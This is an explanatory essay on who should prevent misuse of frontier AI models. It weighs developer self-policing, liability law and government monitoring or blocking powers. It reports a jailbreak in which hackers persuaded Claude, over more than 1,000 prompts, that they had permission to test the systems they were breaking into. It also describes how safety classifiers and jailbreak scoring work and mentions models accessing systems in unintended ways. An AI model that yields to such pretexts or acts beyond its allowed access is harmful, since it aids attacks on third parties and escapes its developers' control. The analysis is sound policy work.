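# Who should prevent the misuse of frontier AI models: their developers or governments?

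## What misuse is, and where it can be stopped

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and people use them to write software, work through documents and do research. Some of these abilities are just as useful to criminals. A model that can find security flaws in a program for its owner to fix can find the same flaws for a thief. People disagree about who should prevent this. Some want the companies to be the first line of defence, a term for whoever runs an activity and so controls its risks directly, before anyone else checks. Others want governments to monitor the companies and have the power to stop a release, want outside examiners to work inside the companies, or want such models banned.

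### Frontier models, misuse and misalignment

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds danger to the definition, counting only models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. It uses "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions it proposes have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. Common usage is closer to the UK definition and refers to any general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The frontier therefore moves, and a model may fall behind it within a year while remaining just as useful for breaking into computer networks as it was at release.

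*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. The definition excludes accidents and incompetence, and Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as harmful is a political question. Theft, extortion and help with weapons of mass destruction are clearly harmful.

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, while in misalignment the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The other two categories are mistakes, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, and structural harms, which arise between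 many parties with no single one at fault. Some cases are mixed, such as a misaligned system that recruits a human criminal.

Public debate often confuses misuse with misalignment. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) suggests that the machines disobeyed, but the story is about people who worked hard to talk a chatbot into helping them steal. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers address misuse by trying to keep dangerous abilities away from certain people, and misalignment by trying to make the model pursue the right aims and to contain it if that fails. The two efforts can conflict, because a model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many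 current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### One cyberattack, seven points of control

Suppose a criminal wants to use a frontier model to break into a company's network. Somebody could stop the attempt or limit the damage at seven or more points between the making of the model and the criminal's arrest. The host in the table is a cloud company that runs the model for customers on its own computers.

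| Point | Developer | Host | Government | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Decides what the model learns | Can check who rents its computers | Only through rules set beforehand | No role |
| Decision to release | Decides | Can decline to carry the model | Only with a legal power to block | No role |
| Access | Can vet customers | Can vet customers | Can restrict who may receive the model | No role |
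| Single request | Can refuse or filter | Can add its own filters | No role in practice | No role |
| Review of the account | Can investigate and ban | Can investigate and ban | Can pass on warnings | Can report an attack |
| Target's defences | Can give defenders early access | Can do the same | Can set security rules | Main actor |
| Police | Can hand over records | Can hand over records | Main actor | Can complain and supply logs |

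At the training stage, a developer can filter the data or teach the model to decline harmful requests. Removing the dangerous ability altogether would be better, but Shah and colleagues report that this remains technically difficult and may interfere with too many legitimate uses. Hacking skill looks especially hard to remove without also removing a model's general skill with software. On its page for *Project Glasswing*, a programme that gives defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity directly to its general ability to understand and modify complex software.

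The developer next decides whether to release the model, and in what form. If it publishes the trained parameters, anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model. The developer gives up most of its control over access, requests and accounts. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off the safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

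If a model runs only on a company's servers, a criminal needs an account to use it. Developers and hosts can check customers' identities, compare them with lists of known offenders, or limit access to vetted groups. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took the last approach in April 2026, when its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access for selected users only. Governments can also restrict access through export controls, as the US government did in June 2026.

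Once inside, the criminal types a request. The model may refuse it, or a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, may block it. But a thief and a professional paid by a network's owner to test it could ask about the most effective ways to hack that network in identical words. Attackers exploit this. In the theft from Mexican government agencies described by the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic's Claude at first refused to help, but the hackers then sent more than 1,000 prompts and persuaded it that they had permission to test the systems. A technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block is called a jailbreak.

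A long series of requests may prove intent, which a single request seldom does. A developer that reviews whole accounts can therefore notice a pattern that no filter would catch in one message, and ban the user. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts linked to the Mexican thefts, but by then the attackers had taken 150 gigabytes of data, so the review did more to hinder the next attack than this one.

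If the developer's measures fail, or if the criminal uses a tool that no developer controls, the target's own defences may still stop the attack. In October 2026 seven South Korean financial firms reported leaks that affected more than 67,000 people. According to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026), the attackers avoided the banks' core networks and probed weaker entry points, including systems that outside contractors and loan agents used. Investigators found traces of an open-source AI tool for automated break-in testing on a server that the attackers probably used. Three of the banks had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before, but this had evidently done little to protect the weaker entry points.

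The police are the last point at which misuse can be stopped. South Korean investigators allege that seven people stole 8.2 million records from some 90 organisations, including hospitals and golf courses, and tried to extort 38 of them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*, one victim complained in June 2026, police caught six suspects between July and September, and they arrested the alleged ringleader on 15 October. He had reportedly begun to use generative AI extensively only in August, two months into the investigation. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group used AI tools on 60 of its targets, so a good part of the damage was probably done after the investigation had begun.

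### Early or late

Anderljung and Hazell group such measures into a "Misuse Chain" that runs from limits on capabilities to mitigation of the harm to the response to it. They observe that later measures are usually better targeted, because by then people know more about what the user did and why, while early measures also restrict legitimate users. To weigh this tradeoff, they multiply two ratios. The value ratio divides the total harm of the misuses by the total benefit of the uses. The targetedness ratio divides the measure's effect on misuse by its effect on use. If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

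A filter's value depends heavily on how well it separates malicious requests from legitimate ones, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one, and a misuse does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.5. A filter that blocks 80% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 40, and the product is 20. If it cannot tell a thief from a professional tester and blocks half of all legitimate requests, targetedness falls to 1.6 and the product to 0.8, which means the filter blocks more good than harm.

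They conclude that limits on capabilities are justified when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large and a well-targeted limit exists. Good defences and competent police may be enough to deal with the theft of a golf club's customer list, but few people would want to rely on the police to deal with a biological weapon. However, an attacker making a biological weapon also needs materials and equipment, and controls on those give society chances to intervene that it doesn't have with a cyberattack.

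### Three meanings of responsibility

People who say that a company or a government "is responsible" for preventing misuse may mean that it is able to prevent the harm, that the law requires it to, or that it must answer for the harm afterwards. The ability, the legal duty and the accountability can belong to different parties.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, focuses on the original developers because they know most about a model's design and control its initial release. It also assigns tasks to cloud providers, hosting platforms, application builders, government agencies and ordinary users, who can at least report what they see. The guidance was voluntary, so it created no legal duty. A company that is able to prevent misuse has a legal duty to do so only if a law or contract imposes one.

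The criminal is the first to be held liable for the harm, under laws against hacking and extortion, but the target of an attack may be liable too. The Korean blackmailers exploited this by threatening their victims with regulatory fines and customers' lawsuits if the thefts became public. Lawmakers can also choose who bears liability. Anderljung and Hazell point to the US rule that limits what a cardholder loses to credit card fraud, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. A similar rule for AI developers would give them a reason to prevent misuse before it happens.

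### How far a government can go

Forms of government involvement differ in how much they leave for the company to decide. The mildest is to ask for voluntary commitments. In July 2023, leading AI companies committed to safety practices such as testing their models and securing them against theft. Disclosure laws go further by requiring companies to publish or report certain facts, much as securities law does for listed companies. California and New York have taken this approach. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, notes this with approval in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*.

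Government monitoring gives officials access to information about models and companies, so they no longer depend on what companies choose to write down. Officials may also test the models themselves, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do. Monitoring alone does not give them the power to forbid anything.

A power to block is the legal authority to stop, delay or reverse the training or release of a particular model. It lets a company go ahead unless the state objects, whereas licensing requires the company to get the state's approval first. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to release a model, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one, for which they find precedents in the US rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. They consider development licences because thieves can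 steal a model before its release, and because companies use models internally well before the public sees them.

A ban can cover a whole class of models or a single model or service. State ownership, in which the government runs frontier development, goes furthest. Ball doubts that this could work in the United States, where foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies and taxpayers would have to pay for the data centres.

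The order is only rough. The power to block is a stronger tool than monitoring, but it would be close to useless to a government that had no monitoring and so couldn't tell when to use it.

### From the 2023 proposal to Claude Mythos Preview

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, based its case for regulation on three problems. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers cannot reliably prevent harmful use of a released model. Capabilities also spread: when Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the parameters online within a week. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to be enough, and that governments should set standards, gain insight into development and enforce compliance.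 However, the models of 2023 did not yet seem to pose severe risks, and they thought that licensing such models might burden developers disproportionately.

For some time, governments relied mostly on voluntary measures. Before an international summit in November 2023, the UK government published a list of nine safety processes for companies, including monitoring for misuse, and said it was not requiring any of them. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was still offering only voluntary guidance, though it warned that safeguards against misuse were often brittle.

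On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model's technical report, *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), explained that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and that broad access could speed up attacks as well as defence. Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company reasoned that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to Willison's (2026) summary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

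The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank leaders to an urgent meeting, although some observers doubted that the model was so dangerous. Ball considered models like this both weapons and the next big thing in software, and thought that leaving the industry alone was now unlikely to work.

Anthropic had decided on its own to withhold the model. It stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had not required it to do so. The decision did not bind anyone else who trained an equally capable model. Ball thought Mythos was about on trend for its size and the computing power behind it, so others could be expected to build models as capable.

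## The case that developers come first

In September 2026 the leaders of five frontier AI companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia signed a declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Two weeks earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had argued that every AI company has the responsibility, incentive and ability to act on safety by itself, according to The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, goes furthest. He called safety an engineering problem and "job one", and said that companies should hold back any product they are not confident in and that doing so requires no new laws, according to Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein*.

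Anthropic holds a milder version of this view. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it describes its own safeguards in detail and then calls for strong regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer. People who agree that developers come first may therefore disagree about whether governments should also have a role.

### Control, knowledge, speed and cost

The first argument is that developers control their models. As long as a model runs only on a company's own servers, only the company can change it, filter it or switch it off, and officials can do so only by ordering the company to act. This argument is much weaker once the model's parameters are public or stolen.

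Developers also know their models best. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the advisory firm Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard that developers are often best positioned to understand what a model can do and how it might fail. Donald Trump has given much the same reason for leaving the task to them, saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. But an intelligence agency may know a good deal more about the attackers, and developers' knowledge of their own models has gaps. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released for general use.

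Supporters add that a developer can change a safeguard within hours, while a law takes months or years. This is true of crude measures. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 on 12 June, with immediate effect, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. A more precise fix took longer, though it was still quick compared with legislation. Anthropic worked with the government on an improved safety classifier, which was ready by 30 June, 18 days later. The company has since promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

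The last argument is that prevention costs less when developers do it. A developer can build one filter and apply it to every customer, whereas the potential victims would each have to protect themselves.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The argument from cost has a long history in the economics of law, and its best-known version comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Calabresi observed that preventing accidents costs money too. He argued that accident law should therefore minimize the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them, and that some accidents will be too expensive to prevent.

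Under a test named after the judge Learned Hand, courts treat a party as negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss, or B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss. A company that declines to spend $10,000 to remove a 1% risk of a $5 million loss is negligent, because the expected loss is $50,000. But the court has to estimate all three numbers, which is difficult. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that it should ask instead which party was in the best position to compare these costs and act on the result. Economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider, or least-cost avoider. If the law makes that party bear the loss, the party will work out for itself which precautions are worth taking.

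Developers are well placed to prevent some harms. An ordinary person can do little to prepare for a biological weapon, while a developer can at least refuse to help design one. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies that found developers to be the least-cost avoiders in most cases. The studies also found that the businesses operating a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between their knowledge and the developer's widens. However, this comparison covers only developers and operators, not the target of an attack or the police.

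For other harms, the user or the victim may be better placed than the developer to prevent them. If a stockbroking firm breaks securities law with the help of a general-purpose model, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the firm far better placed than the developer to have prevented it, since the firm knows the rules and has compliance staff. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on an online forum, argues that a widely available product will sometimes cause harm through misuse unless its maker designs it to withstand misuse. One reader who replied thought that the victim, who is much closer to the harm, would more often be the one able to prevent it at the lowest cost. For example, attackers got into South Korean banks through weak outlying systems. Fixing those systems would have helped against any attacker, whereas a filter on one model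 leaves them vulnerable to attackers using other tools.

The cheapest cost avoider principle is also hard to apply to deliberate misuse. Taken literally, the cheapest cost avoider in a theft is the thief, who could choose not to steal. Calabresi was writing about accidents between parties who respond to costs and whom a court can reach. When the thief is anonymous or abroad, the question becomes which of the other parties can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Those costs are also easy to miscount, because much of a filter's cost falls on the legitimate users it blocks and never appears in the developer's accounts.

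Finally, the argument that developers should come first because they can prevent misuse most cheaply is also an argument for making them liable when they fail to. A purely voluntary arrangement leaves out that liability.

### How the safeguards work

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, describes measures that the Forum's members use or are investigating. Members generally combine several measures because each has known weaknesses.

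**Training to refuse.** Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns both useful and harmful information. They then train it further on examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals. They may also have people compare alternative answers, and adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. In a variant called constitutional AI, an AI system does much of the comparing, using written principles. This further training changes how the model responds, but much of the underlying knowledge remains. An attacker can therefore look for wording that the training did not cover, as the hackers in Mexico did when they claimed to have permission for their tests.

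A safety classifier may be a language model with written instructions on what to look for, or a smaller system the developer has trained for the purpose. Another type, the linear probe, takes less computation and checks the main model's internal activity for signs of a dangerous topic. Because the classifier is separate from the model's training to refuse, an attacker has to get past both, and the developer can improve the classifier without retraining the model.

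A classifier can only estimate the probability that a request is harmful, so the developer has to choose the threshold above which to block it. Let p be that probability, H the harm done by answering a harmful request and B the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one. Blocking makes sense when p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p > B / (B + H). If H is 99 times as large as B, the developer should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 of the requests blocked just above that threshold are harmless.

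Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, and it blocks a much wider range of them for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its classifiers stop clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, ambiguous ones, such as one to find security flaws, and some that are probably innocent. Blocking the probably innocent requests catches more of the harmful ones. It also provides a buffer against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers will unlock something that is probably harmless. Anthropic classes the method that Amazon reported as this kind of jailbreak. More serious jailbreaks unblock a specific harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

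The margin burdens programmers when the model refuses reasonable work. The classifier Anthropic added in June flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic reduces the burden by telling the user about the block and passing the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This lowers B in the formula and so justifies a stricter line.

Anthropic reviews past use of its models for patterns of abuse and may close an account based on what it finds. This may come too late, as it did in the Mexican thefts, and a banned user can return under another name if the company does not check identities.

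**Identity checks and trusted access.** Developers can offer different levels of access to different customers, which helps when the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic evidently checks ordinary customers much less thoroughly, since it could not tell in June which of them were foreign nationals. Even a vetted organisation can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

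A developer may release a model in stages, starting with a small group and widening access as it learns how people use the model. This gives defenders a head start, as with Claude Mythos Preview, but only until another developer releases a comparable model.

A company can help others by sharing what it learns about attackers. Anthropic has committed to telling the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to showing it threat reports before publishing them. It also invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Companies have had no common scale for deciding which of these findings are urgent, so Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for,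 how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

### The first line and the White House accord

The expression "first line" comes from the three-lines model, which banks and other large organisations use to manage risk. The first line is the people who run the business and take the risks, such as a bank's loan officers. The second line is the risk managers and compliance staff, who advise the first and check that it keeps to its limits. The third is the internal auditors, who report to the board on whether the other two are doing their work. External auditors and regulators stand outside the company. Loan officers are in the first line because they see the borrower before anyone else does, but banks still need auditors.

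Trump signed the September 2026 declaration, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House on 29 September. Zuckerberg and Huang signed too, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and xAI's founder Elon Musk. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the declaration's four layers of control, which correspond roughly to parts of the three-lines model.

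| Layer | What the company undertakes | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from accessing systems in unintended ways | First line |
| 2 | Have an internal team check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Second line, with some of the third |
| 3 | Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls | External audit |
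| 4 | Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and oversee repairs | The board |

The accord does not establish a regulator. It is voluntary and, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, carries no penalties and does not oblige companies to publish the results of their audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, and that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. The signatories also agreed that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations.

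The four layers have little to do with misuse in particular. Monitoring a model's capabilities in biology or hacking is a precondition for preventing misuse, but jailbreaks, customer vetting and account closures don't appear in any of the layers. The only specific failure that does appear is a model breaking into systems in unintended ways, which is a problem of misalignment or mistakes. Several signatories' companies had recently disclosed such incidents.

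Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, nevertheless considers the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. A public promise also has some legal weight in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, points out that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

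### Companies that mark their own work

The usual objection is that a company should not certify the safety of a product it is eager to sell. Chand thinks developers are best placed to understand their models, but sees an inherent tension in their both certifying and selling them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that it is wise to rely so heavily on self-policing unless the companies' intentions match the public interest. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, also quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, blames a race between developers that harms the American people. Pascal's point would hold even if every company were honest, because a developer that delays a release bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company who would otherwise have been robbed.

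The signatories reply that they are not the only judges, since the accord brings in outside auditors and a board committee. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Trump expects the companies to monitor one another. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), he told reporters that the signatories' companies are at stake if something goes wrong.

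They also rely on market incentives. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so companies have a strong incentive to make their models more aligned. Zuckerberg added that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety and security concerns without waiting for anyone else. This is a reasonable argument about misalignment, but it does not apply to misuse, because criminals are customers who also want agents that do what they are told, and their victims often are not customers. Developers still face some commercial pressure to prevent misuse, since the banks and software companies that buy these models are also likely targets. Anthropic also lost nearly three weeks of Fable 5 sales after a single reported bypass.

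Liability is the more relevant incentive, and Zuckerberg too says that companies would face "significant" liability if their models caused harm. The extent of that liability is hard to predict. Ramakrishnan, who gives a qualified defence of negligence law for frontier AI, expects that ordinary tort law, under which victims sue for damages, will largely govern frontier development until lawmakers regulate it in advance. A developer might argue that a user who jailbreaks its model breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only against sophisticated jailbreaks, and would require the developer to prove who the user was, that a jailbreak took place, and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly accepts that deliberate circumvention of robust safeguards can fall outside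 a developer's liability, but notes that manufacturers have a duty to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

If the courts follow this reasoning, good safeguards will also be a developer's best legal protection, which is the incentive Zuckerberg has in mind. For now, developers are unsure of their legal exposure. According to Duball, Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply.

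### Leaving it to users and the criminal law

Others would put the main burden on the people who misuse the models. Trump said of frontier models that "they're going to be used for the good", and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch those who misused them. A serious argument for this view is that only the user always knows what a request is for. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that the ability to write a fraudulent email is the same as the ability to write an honest advertisement, so measures aimed at the model tend to be blunt, while measures aimed at particular uses can leave other uses alone. For example, a safety margin in a model hinders a hospital's security team, while a law against extortion does not.

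Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would go partway in this direction by protecting developers from tort claims over users' misuse if they take part in a system of private oversight. Developers would still be liable under specific statutes, such as consumer protection law. Above a certain threshold, the protection could end or shrink to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The plan shows that developers can be protected from tort claims and still be supervised, though it also removes part of the incentive that Zuckerberg cites.

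Punishing users works only if the authorities can find them. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the court's jurisdiction, and that many people who might do harm with AI are anonymous or work for foreign adversaries. It adds that prevention is more valuable where the harm is fast or irreversible. The South Korean police caught the alleged blackmailers, but only after millions of records had been stolen. The threat of punishment will usually influence a stockbroking firm with a licence to lose, but someone preparing a biological weapon may not expect to survive the attack, and no court could make that person pay for the damage. The victims would then bear the loss unless the law also held the developer liable.

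## The case for government monitoring and a power to stop releases

Criminal punishment does not deter an attacker whom no court can reach, and the threat of damages does little to deter a developer that could never pay for the harm. People who want governments to step in earlier usually cite these two problems. They want officials to know what companies are building, test it, and in some cases stop a release before it hurts anyone.

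In a letter to the US Senate in September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies such as Consumer Reports asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. Some developers have moved in the same direction. Anthropic had recommended "flexible, lightweight requirements" on its page about complying with California's disclosure law, but in June 2026 it said in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough, citing the pace of progress and the thousands of serious vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

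### Why the developer's own judgement may fall short

Most of the harm from misuse falls on people who had no part in the decision to release the model. Economists call this an external cost. A company that looks after its own interests will spend too little on preventing such harm, for the same reason that a factory tends to spend too little on filtering its smoke.

Companies also choose much of what outsiders learn about the risk. Brundage and colleagues (2026) find that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. The developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities, but these leave them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the risks it would tolerate. It is also hard to catch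 a company breaking its commitments, because the frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies write that they "may consider" significant actions or will take them "as appropriate".

Developers told a committee of the British House of Commons that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies applied different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

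Governments know things about attackers that companies do not. A developer testing whether its model gives too much help with a pathogen would benefit from knowing which steps have defeated attackers in the past, and some of that knowledge is secret. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for a federal law, lists classified intelligence and expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons among the assets that no private company can replicate. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, says private testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Intelligence agencies can also estimate how soon hostile states will have comparable models. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from a think tank, puts China's AI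 sector about seven to eight months behind the US frontier, which is a rough guide to how much time defenders gain when an American company holds a model back.

Secret knowledge is useful only if it reaches the people who test the models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form. The government also lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. It could acquire all of these, but until then it depends on the companies it would supervise.

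The last argument is that democratic governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer's engineers could show that a release would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deadly attack each year. Their technical training would not equip them to judge whether faster drug research is worth that risk, and the people exposed to it have not agreed to let them decide. The Commons committee concluded that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must determine what risks society should accept. OpenAI agrees that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". But officials have their own biases, and can be too cautious as well as too lax. An official who allows a model that later helps a terrorist will face an inquiry, while nobody is likely to notice the medicine or software repair that a delay prevented.

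In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and used the US Federal Aviation Administration as his example of a regulator. He argued that models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests, and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of any that fail. The comparison fits accidents better than misuse. Aircraft certification mostly concerns whether an aircraft will fail, whereas misuse is closer to hijacking, which governments deal with largely through passenger screening and the police. But design rules also helped against hijacking. After the attacks of September 2001, US regulators made airlines fit reinforced cockpit doors.

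### When liability is not enough

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability lets people choose their own precautions and makes them pay for the harm they cause, while regulation prescribes precautions in advance. Shavell named four considerations that determine which works better.

Shavell compared liability with regulation on four factors. Knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability. If a company understands its risks and precautions better than a regulator does, liability makes use of that knowledge, while the regulator may demand the wrong precautions. Courts also have to work only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator costs money all the time. The other two factors favour regulation when the company cannot pay for the full harm, since it then has little reason to worry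 about losses beyond its means, or when it has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit, for example because victims cannot trace the harm to it.

An invented example shows how limited means distort a company's choice. A precaution costs $30 million and halves a 0.1% chance of $100 billion of harm. The expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million:

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

0.05% × $100 billion = $50 million

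The precaution costs $30 million and saves society an expected $50 million, so it is worth taking. But suppose the company can pay at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt. The precaution then reduces the company's expected bill from $20 million to $10 million. That saving is less than the $30 million cost, so the company skips the precaution.

Changing the liability rule doesn't necessarily help. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so the precaution saves it its full expected liability of $20 million. That is still less than the precaution costs. If the company has to pay for harm whether or not it was careful, the precaution makes financial sense only if the company can pay at least $60 billion.

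A rich company may also skip the precaution if its victims are unlikely to win in court. If the victims had a 50% chance of proving both which model the attacker used and that its safeguards were to blame, the precaution would save a company that could pay any damages $25 million, again less than the precaution costs.

The biggest developers could normally pay far more than the $20 billion in the example. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company. But a developer's market value would probably collapse after a catastrophe it was responsible for, and an engineered pandemic could cost more than any company is worth. The largest developers can easily pay for the damage from ordinary theft and extortion, and their own records may show what the attacker asked the model to do. Shavell's conditions therefore support regulation most strongly for rare disasters,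 and much less for the crimes that make up most known misuse.

Regulation can waste money when officials know less than the companies about which precautions work. If a regulator ordered the same $30 million precaution, but it cut the risk by a twentieth instead of by half, society would spend $30 million to save $5 million. This is a good reason to start with monitoring, since officials who can see what the companies are doing are less likely to order the wrong precautions. Shavell thought that serious risks often call for both regulation and liability. Regulation covers harms that nobody could pay for, and liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that the regulator hasn't thought of.

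### What officials could see, test and stop

Several proposals from 2026 would give governments a larger role. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) set out duties for large developers and a range of ways to block dangerous models. In October the company circulated a narrower draft federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Its chief executive went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined five principles for legislation. These include stopping the training of a model as well as its release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

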